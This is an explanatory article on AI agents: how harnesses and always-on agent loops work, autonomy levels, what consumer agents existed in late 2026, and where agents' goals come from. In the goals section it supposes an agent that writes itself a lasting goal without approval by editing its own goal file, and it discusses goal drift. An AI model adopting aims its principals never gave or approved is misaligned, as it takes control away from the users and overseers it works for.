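# AI agents that set goals, choose tools and persist across sessions: what is deployed and what is only anticipated

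## The five properties claimed for next-generation agents

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in disparate ways since the 1970s. In *ASTELD*, a scheme for classifying agents, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) identify the first viral agent run on a language model as AutoGPT, an open-source program that appeared in March 2023.

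Companies and researchers now describe a next generation of agents with five properties: they would draft their own goals, have access to many tools, keep information between sessions, act on predicted needs before anyone asks, and change their plans as they go. Much of this list appears in coverage of a single product launch. In *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, Keverenge (2026) described OpenAI's new Dots as agents that work towards a user's goals in the background, connect to more than 4,000 apps, carry context between chat programs, and suggest or complete next steps. The goals in that description are still the user's. Whether any agent drafts its own goals depends partly on what the agent does and partly on how "goal" is defined.

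### One small task, step by step

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) therefore counts a model as an agent only when it runs inside a harness, which is software that supplies, at minimum, memory to carry state between calls and tools to act with.

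Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a small job through the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness puts this request at the end of a long text, the prompt, after general instructions, a list of tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the current folder.

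The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request, in a fixed format, for the harness to run something. In Bolin's example, the model requests a command that displays the README. The harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. In the example, that message says the diagram is in place, and control returns to the user.

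Suppose the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed. The harness resends the first request, the tool calls and their results, along with the complaint, so the prompt grows. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, including both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. When the text passes a set length, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing the full record with a shorter substitute, then continues from there.

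A session is the running record of messages and tool calls. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes it as a log that the harness only adds to. Because the log is stored outside the harness, Anthropic engineers can start a new harness after a crash and have it resume from the last event. The memory that matters for the claims about new agents is information that a program stores outside the model and puts back into the context of a later session. Resuming after a crash does not count as this kind of memory, because the restarted harness continues the same session.

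*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes a yes-or-no test for whether software counts as a harness. The software must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools to perceive and change an outside environment, actively manage what enters and leaves the context, and contain at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. The loop lets the system continue after its first answer, and the tools let it do things such as edit a file. A program that blocks file deletion would meet the last condition, but a written instruction to ask before deleting files would not, because the model could ignore it.

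The list does not include memory between sessions, which de Macedo treats as an optional refinement, or any requirement about where the goal comes from. An agent can therefore lack several of the five properties. One model can also have a property in one product and lack it in another, because the harness provides it. The division between model and harness is becoming less clear, though. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that companies now use particular harnesses when training their leading models, and that models tend to take over jobs once done by the harness.

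### A test for each property

The five properties can take the same yes-or-no treatment.

| Claimed property | A system passes if | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts its own goals | it adopts a lasting aim that no person gave it or approved, and serves that aim over many runs | it divides a given goal into steps |
| Reaches many tools | in one run it selects and uses tools in several outside applications that the request did not name | it has a long catalogue of tools that nobody has connected |
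| Keeps state between sessions | in a new session it correctly uses something from an earlier one that nobody has supplied again | it rereads the transcript of the current session |
| Acts first on predicted needs | it acts on a prediction about the user when no current message or explicit schedule asked it to | it sends a summary at the hour the user set |
| Changes its plans | when a result rules out a planned step, it revises the remaining steps and carries on without a person rewriting the plan | it repeats the failed step |

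A run, in the first two rows, is one stretch of work between an agent's waking and its going back to sleep.

The test for goals is the strictest, as the README job helps to show. An agent that decides to read the source code before drawing the diagram has set itself a subgoal, an intermediate aim that serves a goal it was given. An agent that finishes the diagram and offers to write the missing installation guide has proposed a task, which a person can accept or decline. An agent would set its own goal if it took on the upkeep of the documentation as a lasting responsibility, without anyone having given or approved it, and came back to it the next week. People use "sets its own goals" for all three, but only the last would be a real departure from software that does what somebody asked for.

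The test for tools is the loosest, because no natural cutoff separates "several" from "few". Passing any of the tests once would prove only that the behavior is possible; how often it works would still have to be measured.

### Who supplies the goal?

Lassiter and Bent find no widely accepted definition of an AI agent and compare two companies' versions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as language models that direct their own processes and tool use and control how they accomplish tasks. Neither definition has the model choosing the task. This confusion over what an agent is also affects users. In work by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent cite, people hesitated to issue prompts because they could not tell how far an agent might go.

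Researchers disagree more sharply about "agentic AI", a label that some reserve for something beyond ordinary agents. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 articles, defines it as an autonomous entity capable of "generating strategic objectives through intelligent reasoning and planning". In the review's comparison, an AI agent carries out tasks when triggered, while agentic AI initiates and pursues goals proactively. Its definition also requires several agents working together under a central coordinator, which would exclude any single model in a loop, however capable. Another survey, *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026), also includes formulating goals and adapting objectives in its definition, and a third, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), contrasts passive systems with ones that "actively formulate goals".

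Many definitions are less demanding and do not require agents to set their own goals. Li and colleagues require persistent state, multi-step plans, outside tools and action without approval of every step, but the agent pursues "user-specified goals". Singapore's government framework for agentic AI, which Raji and Bashir (2026) quote in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, also describes agents as working towards a goal that the user defines. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on small and medium-sized companies, requires only that the system interpret a goal, break it into steps and act within defined boundaries.

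The two camps may be closer than their wording suggests. Haque and colleagues describe goal-oriented behaviour as breaking complex tasks into smaller steps or goals. Elsewhere they expect next-generation systems to interpret high-level objectives and plan how to meet them, which presupposes that somebody supplied the objectives. The finance survey mentions formulating goals and decomposing tasks together. If the goals in these papers are subgoals, the agent that opened the README before editing it already qualifies. Setting its own goals would be a much stronger property, and a definition cannot settle whether any system has it.

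Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, gives agentic systems four properties. They are persistent, accumulating state over long periods. They are autonomous, deciding when to act as well as responding to requests. They are goal-directed, and they work in open environments, where nobody has written down in advance everything the tools and surroundings might do.

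Foster concedes that none of these is new taken singly. Kubernetes operators, programs that keep a group of servers in a desired condition, run for long periods and act without prompting. But a developer wrote the rule that such a program follows, and the rule was complete before the program started. An agent in Foster's sense works out a course of action while it runs, for a goal it may never have met before. The formal version describes an agent by four components, (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*):

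- *G* is the specification of the goal, which may be partial and may evolve.
- Π is the policy generator, which produces courses of action from goals, observations, memory and available capabilities.
- *M* is memory that persists across interactions.
- *E* is the interface to the environment: the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive.

Four of the five claimed properties fit this scheme fairly easily. *M* covers keeping state, *E* covers reaching tools, and Π covers changing plans, since its output can be a revised subgoal. Acting before being asked falls under Foster's notion of autonomy, though deciding when to act is a weaker requirement than predicting what somebody needs. The fifth property, drafting one's own goals, does not fit, because a human principal provides the goals in Foster's architecture and the agent pursues "goals it has been given". Foster leaves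 open who may create or modify a goal, and whether an observation may change the goal itself or only beliefs about how to reach it.

A wider survey of the literature gives a similar picture, with large caveats. Raji and Bashir tabulated the attributes of agentic AI across 21 scholarly works. By their count, goal complexity appears in 16 works, autonomy in 15, adaptability and interaction with an environment in 14 each, and learning in 13. Workflow optimisation and the coordination of several agents appear in nine each, and temporal coherence, meaning consistent operation over time with the help of memory, appears in one.

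The table credits only one author in 21 with naming memory, but Raji and Bashir point out that others discuss it under different names, so the count partly reflects word choice. They started from about 995 works on AI governance, removed 552 on physical devices such as drones and 389 on other kinds of AI, and then dropped 33 of the remaining 54 for lack of peer review. The 21 works left are mostly conceptual and legal writing from 2020 to 2025, which is a poor guide to what engineers were building in 2026. Still, the eight attributes do not include choosing one's own goals. "Goal complexity" refers to definite, complex goals that people engineer agents to pursue.

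### Five levels of autonomy

"Autonomy" appears in nearly all of these accounts, usually without a scale. The scale used here comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted it to sort companies' in-house agents by risk. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they grade it by the role left to the user. They compare the levels using the same model, the same tools and the same request, which asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

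| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans the research | direct the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | drafts a plan and works on its share of it | edit the plan, divide the work, take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | leads the planning and the work, asking for preferences on the way | comment, request changes, pause the agent |
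| 4 | Approver | displays its plan for information and stops only for things like a login screen or a sign-off | supply credentials, approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | delivers a finished report | read the activity log or hit the emergency off-switch |

On this view autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent ranks low on the scale if it has to consult its user before each action. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's tools can widen or restrict its agency. Their example of high autonomy with very little agency is a program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day.

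Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level on the scale by running it on test tasks without help, then adding user involvement round by round until it reaches a required success rate. But an agent might fail the unaided round because its designers made it wait for approval, or because it is not good enough at the task. The final score does not show which, although the framework depends on distinguishing the two.

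An agent's level also doesn't show who chose its goal. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so agents at every level, including the fifth, start from a request. The level 5 agent in their example does invent research questions, but these are subgoals because they all serve the topic it was assigned. At the other end of the scale, a level 1 agent may suggest new work and then wait for approval. A hypothetical agent that adopted a lasting aim of its own but asked permission before every risky step would look like level 4 if judged only by the user's role. The "user" may also be another AI agent, so a user's request doesn't necessarily come from a person.

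### From research result to measured use

A property can also exist in several senses. It may be shown in research, meaning somebody has built a system that passes the test in an experiment. It may be in limited preview, open to selected customers or applicants, or generally available to anyone on the right plan in an eligible country. It may be on by default, so nobody has to switch it on. Or it may be measured in use, with data on how often people rely on it and what they let it do.

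Announcements often blur these stages. Keverenge reported, for example, that Dots was rolling out gradually to three paid plans in eligible markets, so a paying customer could read about the agents before being able to use one. A single product can also have features at different stages. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* offered one feature of the agent service only to customers who requested access, and put others, including memory, into public beta. A public beta falls between limited preview and general availability, since people can try it but the company has not declared it finished.

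A product does not have to go through these stages in order. A company can switch a feature on for millions of people and publish nothing about what they do with it. Another feature can be generally available for a year while most customers leave it off or require the agent to ask for approval before it acts. With that approval requirement, software built for level 5 may operate at level 4 in practice.

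## How an always-on agent runs, and which ones are available

The agent that added a diagram to a README started when a user made a request and stopped when the job was done. To return to a long-term goal the following week, or to act before anyone asked, it would need a program to start it while its user was doing something else. Companies sell agents that run this way as "always-on". An always-on agent is one that events or timers start repeatedly and that keeps stored state between runs.

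Anthropic's *Building always-on agents*, a guide for developers published in November 2026, uses "always on" to describe the user's experience. The agent itself is asleep most of the time, meaning that no model is running for it and it uses no tokens, the word fragments by which companies measure and bill a model's text.

### The cycle

Suppose an agent watches a household's internet bill, a job that OpenAI suggests for its dots. In the guide's terms, the work would go like this:

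1. The agent is asleep. A database holds its notes, including the usual price of $60 a month and the user's instruction to look out for increases.
2. An event arrives, in this case an email from the provider with a bill for $75.
3. A session starts. The harness puts together a prompt from the agent's general instructions, the stored notes and the email.
4. The loop runs as it did in Codex. The model opens the bill, compares the prices, searches for a better deal and drafts a message to the user.
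5. The run writes back to the stored state. The notes now include the new price and the fact that the user has a warning to answer.
6. The agent goes back to sleep.

If the user answers the next morning, the answer is another event, which starts the cycle again. The new run has information about the $75 bill only because the previous run saved a note or the harness supplies the old transcript.

According to the guide, an always-on agent differs from others in the architecture around its loop, which has five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Memory determines what the notes contain, and permissions determine whether the agent may switch providers or only suggest it. The inbox, timers and outbox make sure the agent starts when it should and its results reach somebody once.

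Cloudflare, which rents out computing infrastructure, describes the same arrangement in *Long-running agents*. An agent on its platform exists continuously but runs intermittently, hibernating after about two minutes with nothing to do. A web request, a live connection from a browser, a call from another program, an email or a stored alarm can wake it. The platform then reloads the agent's state from a database, but anything held only in working memory is lost.

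Cloudflare's platform can evict an agent after roughly 70 to 140 seconds of apparent inactivity, which can interrupt an agent that is waiting for a slow answer from a language model. Developers can add a heartbeat, a signal that keeps resetting the clock, but Cloudflare recommends this only for work that lasts minutes. For a 20-minute software test, the agent should instead start the test, leave an address for the result and sleep until the result wakes it.

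"Asleep" means slightly different things for different agents. OpenClaw, a free agent that people install on their own computers, runs as a daemon, a program that stays active in the background. Its harness is therefore always on, but the model does nothing until the harness calls it.

### Why events go through an inbox

The simplest way to wake an agent is to let every event source call it directly. For example, the email service calls it when a message arrives, and the calendar does so when an appointment changes. According to Anthropic's guide, with this design two events that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event entirely.

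Both could happen with the internet bill. If the provider sends the bill and, a second later, a notice that a promotional price has ended, two runs start. Both read a note showing that the user has not been warned, so both send a warning. If instead the agent crashes while handling the only email, there is no other record that the email needed attention, and the user learns about the charge from a bank statement.

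An event inbox separates the arrival of an event from the work on it. The guide's simplest version has three components:

- a durable list of events, usually a table in a database;
- a handler, usually a web address that receives each event and writes it to the list;
- a worker, usually a background program, that reads from the list and starts the agent.

The handler does very little, so it can record both emails even while the agent is busy. A worker takes one event at a time for each agent, which prevents competing runs. The inbox tracks the status of every event, so the worker can find unfinished events after a crash.

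The same event may also arrive twice, because outside services commonly resend a notification when they receive no acknowledgment. The inbox can remove the second copy, for instance by comparing identifiers. This doesn't help with the bill and the promotional notice, which are different events with different identifiers. To treat them as one matter, the agent needs its notes from the first when it handles the second, which is another reason to take them in turn.

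### Timers and the outbox

An agent should notice some things that produce no event. If the user asks the provider for a refund and the provider never answers, no email arrives to wake the agent. A timer can produce the missing event, for example by waking the agent after seven days to check for an answer.

The timer has to outlast the run that set it. Cloudflare distinguishes schedules that its software stores in a database, which survive restarts, from ordinary timers in a running program, which disappear when the agent hibernates and so can't wake it.

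Restarts can also duplicate scheduled tasks. Cloudflare's example is an agent that manages a project, checking deadlines at nine every morning and progress every half hour. It sets up these schedules each time it starts. The code for the morning check therefore includes an option that makes the request idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Without that option, an agent that had restarted ten times could run ten deadline checks at nine o'clock and send its users ten reminders.

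A timer can be enough to run a useful agent. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (2026), software developer Dan Holloran describes one that works on eight of his code repositories. Five times a day, a Mac mini starts a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent sorts reported problems, repairs failed automatic tests and builds features that Holloran requested the night before. It submits the changes for review, Holloran decides which to accept, and the next run starts from whatever has changed. Much of the state carried between runs is in the repositories.

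Anthropic sells a hosted version of the timer called "scheduled deployments". A developer writes a schedule, and the agent starts a new session at each scheduled time. The Japanese company Rakuten uses this to turn spreadsheet data into weekly and monthly reports. A weekly report may not need anything from last week's session, but an agent that follows up on unanswered requests needs information from earlier sessions, so the developer has to give it somewhere to store what it learned.

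In software engineering generally, an outbox is a stored list of outgoing messages waiting to be sent. The agent adds its warning about the bill to the list, and a separate program delivers the warning and marks it as sent. If the agent contacts the user directly instead, it may crash after sending the warning but before recording that it did so. The inbox would then still show the event as unfinished, and the worker, which retries unfinished events so that none are lost, would start another run that sends the warning again.

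Cloudflare's sample code has a gap of this kind. The agent saves a checkpoint after gathering what it needs for a task, hands the task to a second agent, and saves another checkpoint when the result comes back. After a crash, it resumes according to the last checkpoint. If it crashes after the second agent finishes but before saving the second checkpoint, the whole task is done again. Reading a document twice costs a little money, but emailing a client twice could be embarrassing.

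For such cases Cloudflare offers an idempotency key, a label attached to a job so that the software can recognize a repeated request and avoid starting the job twice. An outbox can use the same kind of key, but a small gap remains because the program that delivers messages can crash after sending one but before marking it as sent. A payment service can check the key and block a second charge. Ordinary email has no such check, so the designer must accept either an occasional duplicate or an occasional message that never goes out.

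A message that arrives only once can also be wrong because it is late. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, cautions in a section called "Durable is not the same as correct" that circumstances can change while an agent waits. A warning about the bill is no use to somebody who changed providers during the outage. Cloudflare similarly advises that if an interrupted reply is more than a few minutes old, a developer may prefer to save the partial text rather than have the agent continue it, since the user may no longer expect an answer.

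Users can have a dot report in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. On October 28, 2026, OpenAI also began letting some subscribers in the United States text with their dots, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). A dot can text first when it has an update, but it can text only its own user.

### What waking costs

Every run uses tokens even when there is nothing to do, because the model has to read its instructions and notes to find that out. The table counts 5,000 tokens per run for this reading, a round number chosen for the example, and nothing else.

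| How often the agent wakes | Runs a day | Tokens a day | Tokens in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| every 15 minutes | 96 | 480,000 | 14.4 million |
| every 30 minutes | 48 | 240,000 | 7.2 million |
| five times a day | 5 | 25,000 | 750,000 |

At 15-minute intervals, the agent uses 480,000 tokens a day before it does any useful work. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, this costs 96 cents a day, or about $29 a month. One enthusiast might accept that, but a company with a million such users would pay for 480 billion tokens a day, most of them used on checks that find nothing has happened.

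The assumption of 5,000 tokens per run is also fairly low. Cloudflare notes that the simplest way to restore an agent's train of thought is to give the model the whole conversation history again, but the model then has to process all of it. With a history of 100,000 tokens, 96 runs would use 9.6 million tokens a day, twenty times as many. Writing a short summary before the agent goes to sleep avoids most of that processing, but the summary may leave out something that matters later.

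Cheaper models have made always-on agents less expensive to run, though perhaps less so for waking them than for the work that follows. Anthropic's guide gives falling cost as one of two reasons for the recent return of always-on agents. The other is that newer models are better at understanding what users want and when to check with them. Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than its predecessor, Opus 5, on one benchmark of long programming tasks, and 40% less on typical workloads.

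Both figures come from the company that sells the models, and the larger one measures the cost of a *solved task*, which excludes runs that find no new bill. If a newer model saves money by reaching the answer in fewer steps, it saves nothing on these runs, because their only step is reading 5,000 tokens. A lower price per token would help, and so would running the model less often.

Developers can often use ordinary code to wake an agent only when there is something for it to do. Cloudflare's example is an agent that has ordered a video and must keep checking whether it is ready. A few lines of code can do this without calling a language model, so the checks use no tokens. The code checks after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 minutes, and the gaps keep growing to a maximum of ten minutes. A job that lasts an hour takes 12 checks, compared with 60 at one a minute. An event such as an incoming email requires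 no repeated checks.

An always-on agent incurs charges for computing as well as for tokens. Cloudflare gives the example of 10,000 agents, each active 1% of the time. With a conventional rented server for each agent, all 10,000 servers would run around the clock. If the agents hibernate when idle, only about 100 are active at any moment, and the customer pays for no computing while an agent is dormant. Cloudflare sells the hibernating arrangement, but its arithmetic is right for agents that are idle that often.

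Starting a session also takes time. An early version of Anthropic's hosted service had to prepare an isolated working environment for every session, even those that never used one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a redesign in which the agent requests an environment only when it needs one. The median wait for the model's first token fell by roughly 60%, and the wait in the slowest 5% of cases fell by over 90%. Agents that wake often and usually find nothing to do benefit most from such a change.

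The expense has affected who can use these products. OpenAI at first offered dots to individuals only on its Pro plan, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the reporter Sabrina Ortiz that dots needed a great deal of computing. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI later extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra charge and credited efficiency improvements for the change.

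### Which systems people can use

OpenClaw came before most of the commercial products. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it on November 24, 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It ran on a Mac, took instructions through WhatsApp and used Anthropic's Claude as its model. After Anthropic raised concerns about the trademark, the project briefly became Moltbot, then became OpenClaw on January 29, 2026. Li and colleagues credit it with making autonomous agents accessible to people without technical skills, but they also document serious security problems. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and the project moved to a foundation.

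People still use it for home-made automation. Mithun MK, in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, describes a consultant in Bengaluru whose OpenClaw setup summarizes the previous day's important emails and is being extended to track food about to expire. Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, is a similar open-source program. Either can run on the user's own hardware or on a cheap rented server.

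The large companies' personal agents arrived within a few weeks of one another in the autumn of 2026. The table gives their status in early December and also lists two simpler scheduling services that developers and ChatGPT users can set up.

| System | Maker | Release | Who can use it | Where it runs | What wakes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Peter Steinberger, later a foundation | November 24, 2025; present name January 29, 2026 | anyone, as open-source software | the user's computer or a rented server | messages in chat apps |
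| Claude scheduled deployments | Anthropic | 2026, public beta | developers on the Claude Platform | Anthropic's hosted service | a schedule, or a developer starting a run |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | OpenAI | upgraded version opened to free accounts in August 2026 | free and paid accounts | ChatGPT | a schedule; on paid accounts, also events in Gmail, Slack or GitHub |
| Muse | Meta | mid-September 2026 | consumers, free of charge | not stated | messages; changes in a connected inbox or calendar |
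| dots | OpenAI | September 29, 2026; Plus on December 2 | adults on Plus and Pro; Business; eligible Enterprise workspaces | a cloud computer for each dot | messages and calls; background checks of connected apps |
| Claude Duet | Anthropic | October 21, 2026, research preview | paying US subscribers, through a waitlist | not stated | messages; matters in the inbox or calendar |

The entry on ChatGPT's scheduled tasks comes from Bonifacic (2026), *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*. The tool falls short of an always-on agent because the user writes each instruction and chooses what triggers it. Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, do more on their own. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a dot that "looks for ways to help in the background" by reading the apps its user has connected.

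The table leaves out four products whose launch dates and terms of access are uncertain: Google's Gemini Spark, xAI's Grok Bot, Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot and Amazon Quick. By mid-October, Mithun MK was describing Gemini Spark as a personal agent. Later that month, Siegler (2026) noted in *Profoundly Proactive* that Grok Bot was climbing the App Store chart, with Copilot not far behind.

**Claude Duet** is the most restricted of the new personal agents. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* describes an assistant that looks after a user's inbox, calendar and follow-ups and messages them when something needs attention. Bonifacic's (2026) *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* reports that subscribers in the United States can join a waitlist. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* calls it a research preview for paying customers.

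**Dots** have moved through the stages of availability much faster. OpenAI introduced them on September 29, 2026 at its annual developer conference and, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, presented them as helpers for jobs such as scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging software. At first, OpenAI released them gradually to eligible adults on its Pro and Business Premium plans, but Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had to wait. Access was expensive for individuals, since Pro starts at $100 a month.

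OpenAI tested dots with some Plus subscribers in November, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. On December 2 it opened them to Plus subscribers everywhere it supports the product. OpenAI also extended them to the European countries it had left out, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which lists Business Standard alongside the more expensive Business plan.

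OpenAI also changed the default for large organizations. At launch, the Enterprise version was a beta that OpenAI left switched off. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, dots are available by default from November 18 in eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, unless an administrator opts out. Ortiz gives January 13, 2027 as the date they will be turned on, but appears to have confused this with a billing date. oaoage's *dots* (2026), a Japanese news item, reports that Enterprise customers already have dots on by default, can use them free until January 13 and will pay from January 14. In its December announcement, OpenAI also says that the default is already on.

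"On by default" here means that a member of the organization can create a personal dot without waiting for an administrator to enable the feature. An employee may have this option without having an agent running in the background.

**Muse** has the clearest evidence of a large audience. It is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a share of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the technology newsletter Platformer. Siegler found it still at the top of the App Store six weeks after launch. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that over 10 million people used it, a figure that Fortune put in an October 22 headline and repeated beside Shao (2026), *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet*.

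The ten million people who used Muse in about five weeks could include some who tried it once and never connected an inbox. Siegler, who is enthusiastic about these assistants, thinks most people still have no idea what to do with them. The best-known number for OpenClaw is its stars on GitHub, the website where developers share code, which passed 360,000 by late April 2026. Stars are an even less direct measure of users because they are closer to bookmarks. People can give one without installing the program, and those who install it may not give one.

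## Where an agent's goals come from

A timer can start an agent with nobody present, but it doesn't determine the agent's goal. The phrase "drafts its own goals" covers at least five arrangements, which differ in what a person contributes. A household that wants help with its budget could encounter all five.

| Source of the goal | In the household budget | What the harness holds |
|---|---|---|
| A person states the task | The family asks how much it spent on groceries in November | the request, in the prompt |
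| The agent sets a subgoal | To answer, the agent first downloads the card statement | a task list |
| The agent proposes a task and a person accepts | The agent offers to cancel an unused streaming subscription, and the family agrees | a suggestion waiting for an answer |
| The agent starts a task under a standing goal | The family sets a limit of $4,000 a month; when spending runs high, the agent starts comparing insurance prices | a goal file that a person wrote or approved |
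| The agent adopts a self-set goal | Nobody has mentioned retirement, but the agent decides that the parents should retire at 60 and works towards this every week | a goal file that the agent wrote without approval |

The rows classify goals rather than agents, so one agent can work on goals from several rows in the same afternoon.

### How a harness produces each kind of goal

A stated task runs through the same loop that Codex used for the README. The examples in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) are stated tasks, such as a user's request to "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four".

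In this basic version, the model also decides when the job is done, and it may stop too early. A developer can instead write a rubric describing a finished job and have a second model, the grader, check the work against it. Anthropic began offering this to developers in May 2026 under the name "outcomes". The grader works in its own context window, so the agent's reasoning doesn't influence it. If the work falls short, the grader identifies what needs to change and the agent tries again. In Anthropic's own tests, success rates were up to 10 points higher than with an ordinary loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks.

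For the grocery question, a rubric might require every transaction to appear exactly once and the categories to add up to the statement total. Nobody would have to review each attempt, but a person would still have decided what success means. If the family asked the agent to write the rubric too, the agent would have some influence over the goal.

Subgoals usually go into a task list, which the model writes and the harness puts back into the prompt as the work proceeds. For the grocery question, the list might include getting the statement, identifying the food shops, and deciding how to treat a supermarket that also sells petrol. In larger jobs, one agent can pass a subgoal to another. Anthropic's service lets a lead agent divide a job and delegate each piece to a specialist agent with its own model, prompt and tools. The specialist receives its piece as an ordinary request, even though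 no person wrote it, so finding where its goal came from means following the chain of requests back to a person.

An agent sometimes pursues a subgoal that serves no purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent tested on grid worlds, simple maps of squares, where it had to use a key to get through a door, which it did reliably. When the researchers removed the door, the task became easier and the key useless, but the agent did slightly worse. It also took quite different routes depending on whether a key was present. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not always suppress the association. An agent that had read a lot of budgeting advice might similarly start looking for savings when the family only wanted a total. Such a distraction ends with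 the task, whereas a lasting aim would continue beyond it.

When an agent proposes a task, the harness must hold the suggestion until somebody answers it. Keverenge describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. After the user picks one, the dot pulls up the order and waits for approval before placing it, so the user consents once to the task and again to the purchase.

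A user can also accept a goal after the agent has done much of the work. Reynar repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice on its own initiative, and sent it after he approved.

A standing goal is stored in a goal file, one of the notes that an always-on agent reads each time it resumes work. The family's file might contain the $4,000 limit, a rule against touching the savings account, and notes on what the agent has already tried. The model compares these with the latest transactions and decides which tasks, if any, would serve the goal the family set.

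Dots belong here by OpenAI's own description. In its launch announcement, which Reynar quotes, OpenAI says that dots "can work towards your goals 24/7". It also describes them at work inside the company: "A bug appears in Slack, and dots immediately start investigating." Nobody requests that particular investigation, but OpenAI presumably wants its bugs found.

The goals of OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams build and share, are closer to stated tasks. According to Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*, users can schedule the agents to run automatically or have them respond to requests in Slack. A team that schedules a weekly report states the task once, and the agent repeats it.

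An agent can set its own goals without extra machinery if the harness loads a goal file at the start of each session and lets the model edit it. Later sessions will treat a goal the model adds like any other in the file. This can be prevented by requiring approval for changes to the file. Without that requirement, it depends on whether the model ever adds a goal while it has other work to do. A developer can check the approval requirement in the harness settings, but has to measure the model's behavior.

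As their makers describe them, none of the products above belongs in this last row. Those descriptions are good evidence of what the companies intend and want customers to believe, but weaker evidence of what the agents do. A dot could in principle pursue an aim its user never gave it, regardless of what OpenAI's announcement promised.

In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues find that current agentic systems can plan, use tools and divide up tasks but "remain dependent on externally specified instructions". Most of the work they review under "goal formulation" concerns subgoals. For example, some reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from rewards, find useful intermediate objectives by analyzing their past attempts. Akinrele and colleagues conclude that such methods are mostly limited to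 particular domains and lack the intrinsic drives needed for open-ended exploration.

Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually departs from its intended objective as interactions accumulate. It could be mistaken for a goal the agent set itself. For example, an agent that starts by buying groceries and is later comparing pension funds may have lost track of its original goal without ever adopting a new one.

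The taxonomy is a narrative survey based on a reading of other people's work, and it includes no tests of its own. An agent's dependence on instructions in normal use also does not show what it would do without them.

### From task lists to self-made curricula

The first popular agents already generated their own tasks. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) cites AutoGPT and a similar program, BabyAGI, as demonstrations of sustained autonomous operation. A BabyAGI user typed in an objective and a first task. The program used a language model to carry out the task and generate new ones based on the result, then put the list in order and moved on to the next task. The list could grow indefinitely, which made the program appear to take initiative, but every task was meant to serve the user's objective.

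Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, had more freedom to choose its goals. A language model proposed each new task based on what the agent had and could already do, and the agent saved the code for successful skills to reuse later. Its designers still supplied the overall aim, which was to discover as many diverse things as possible.

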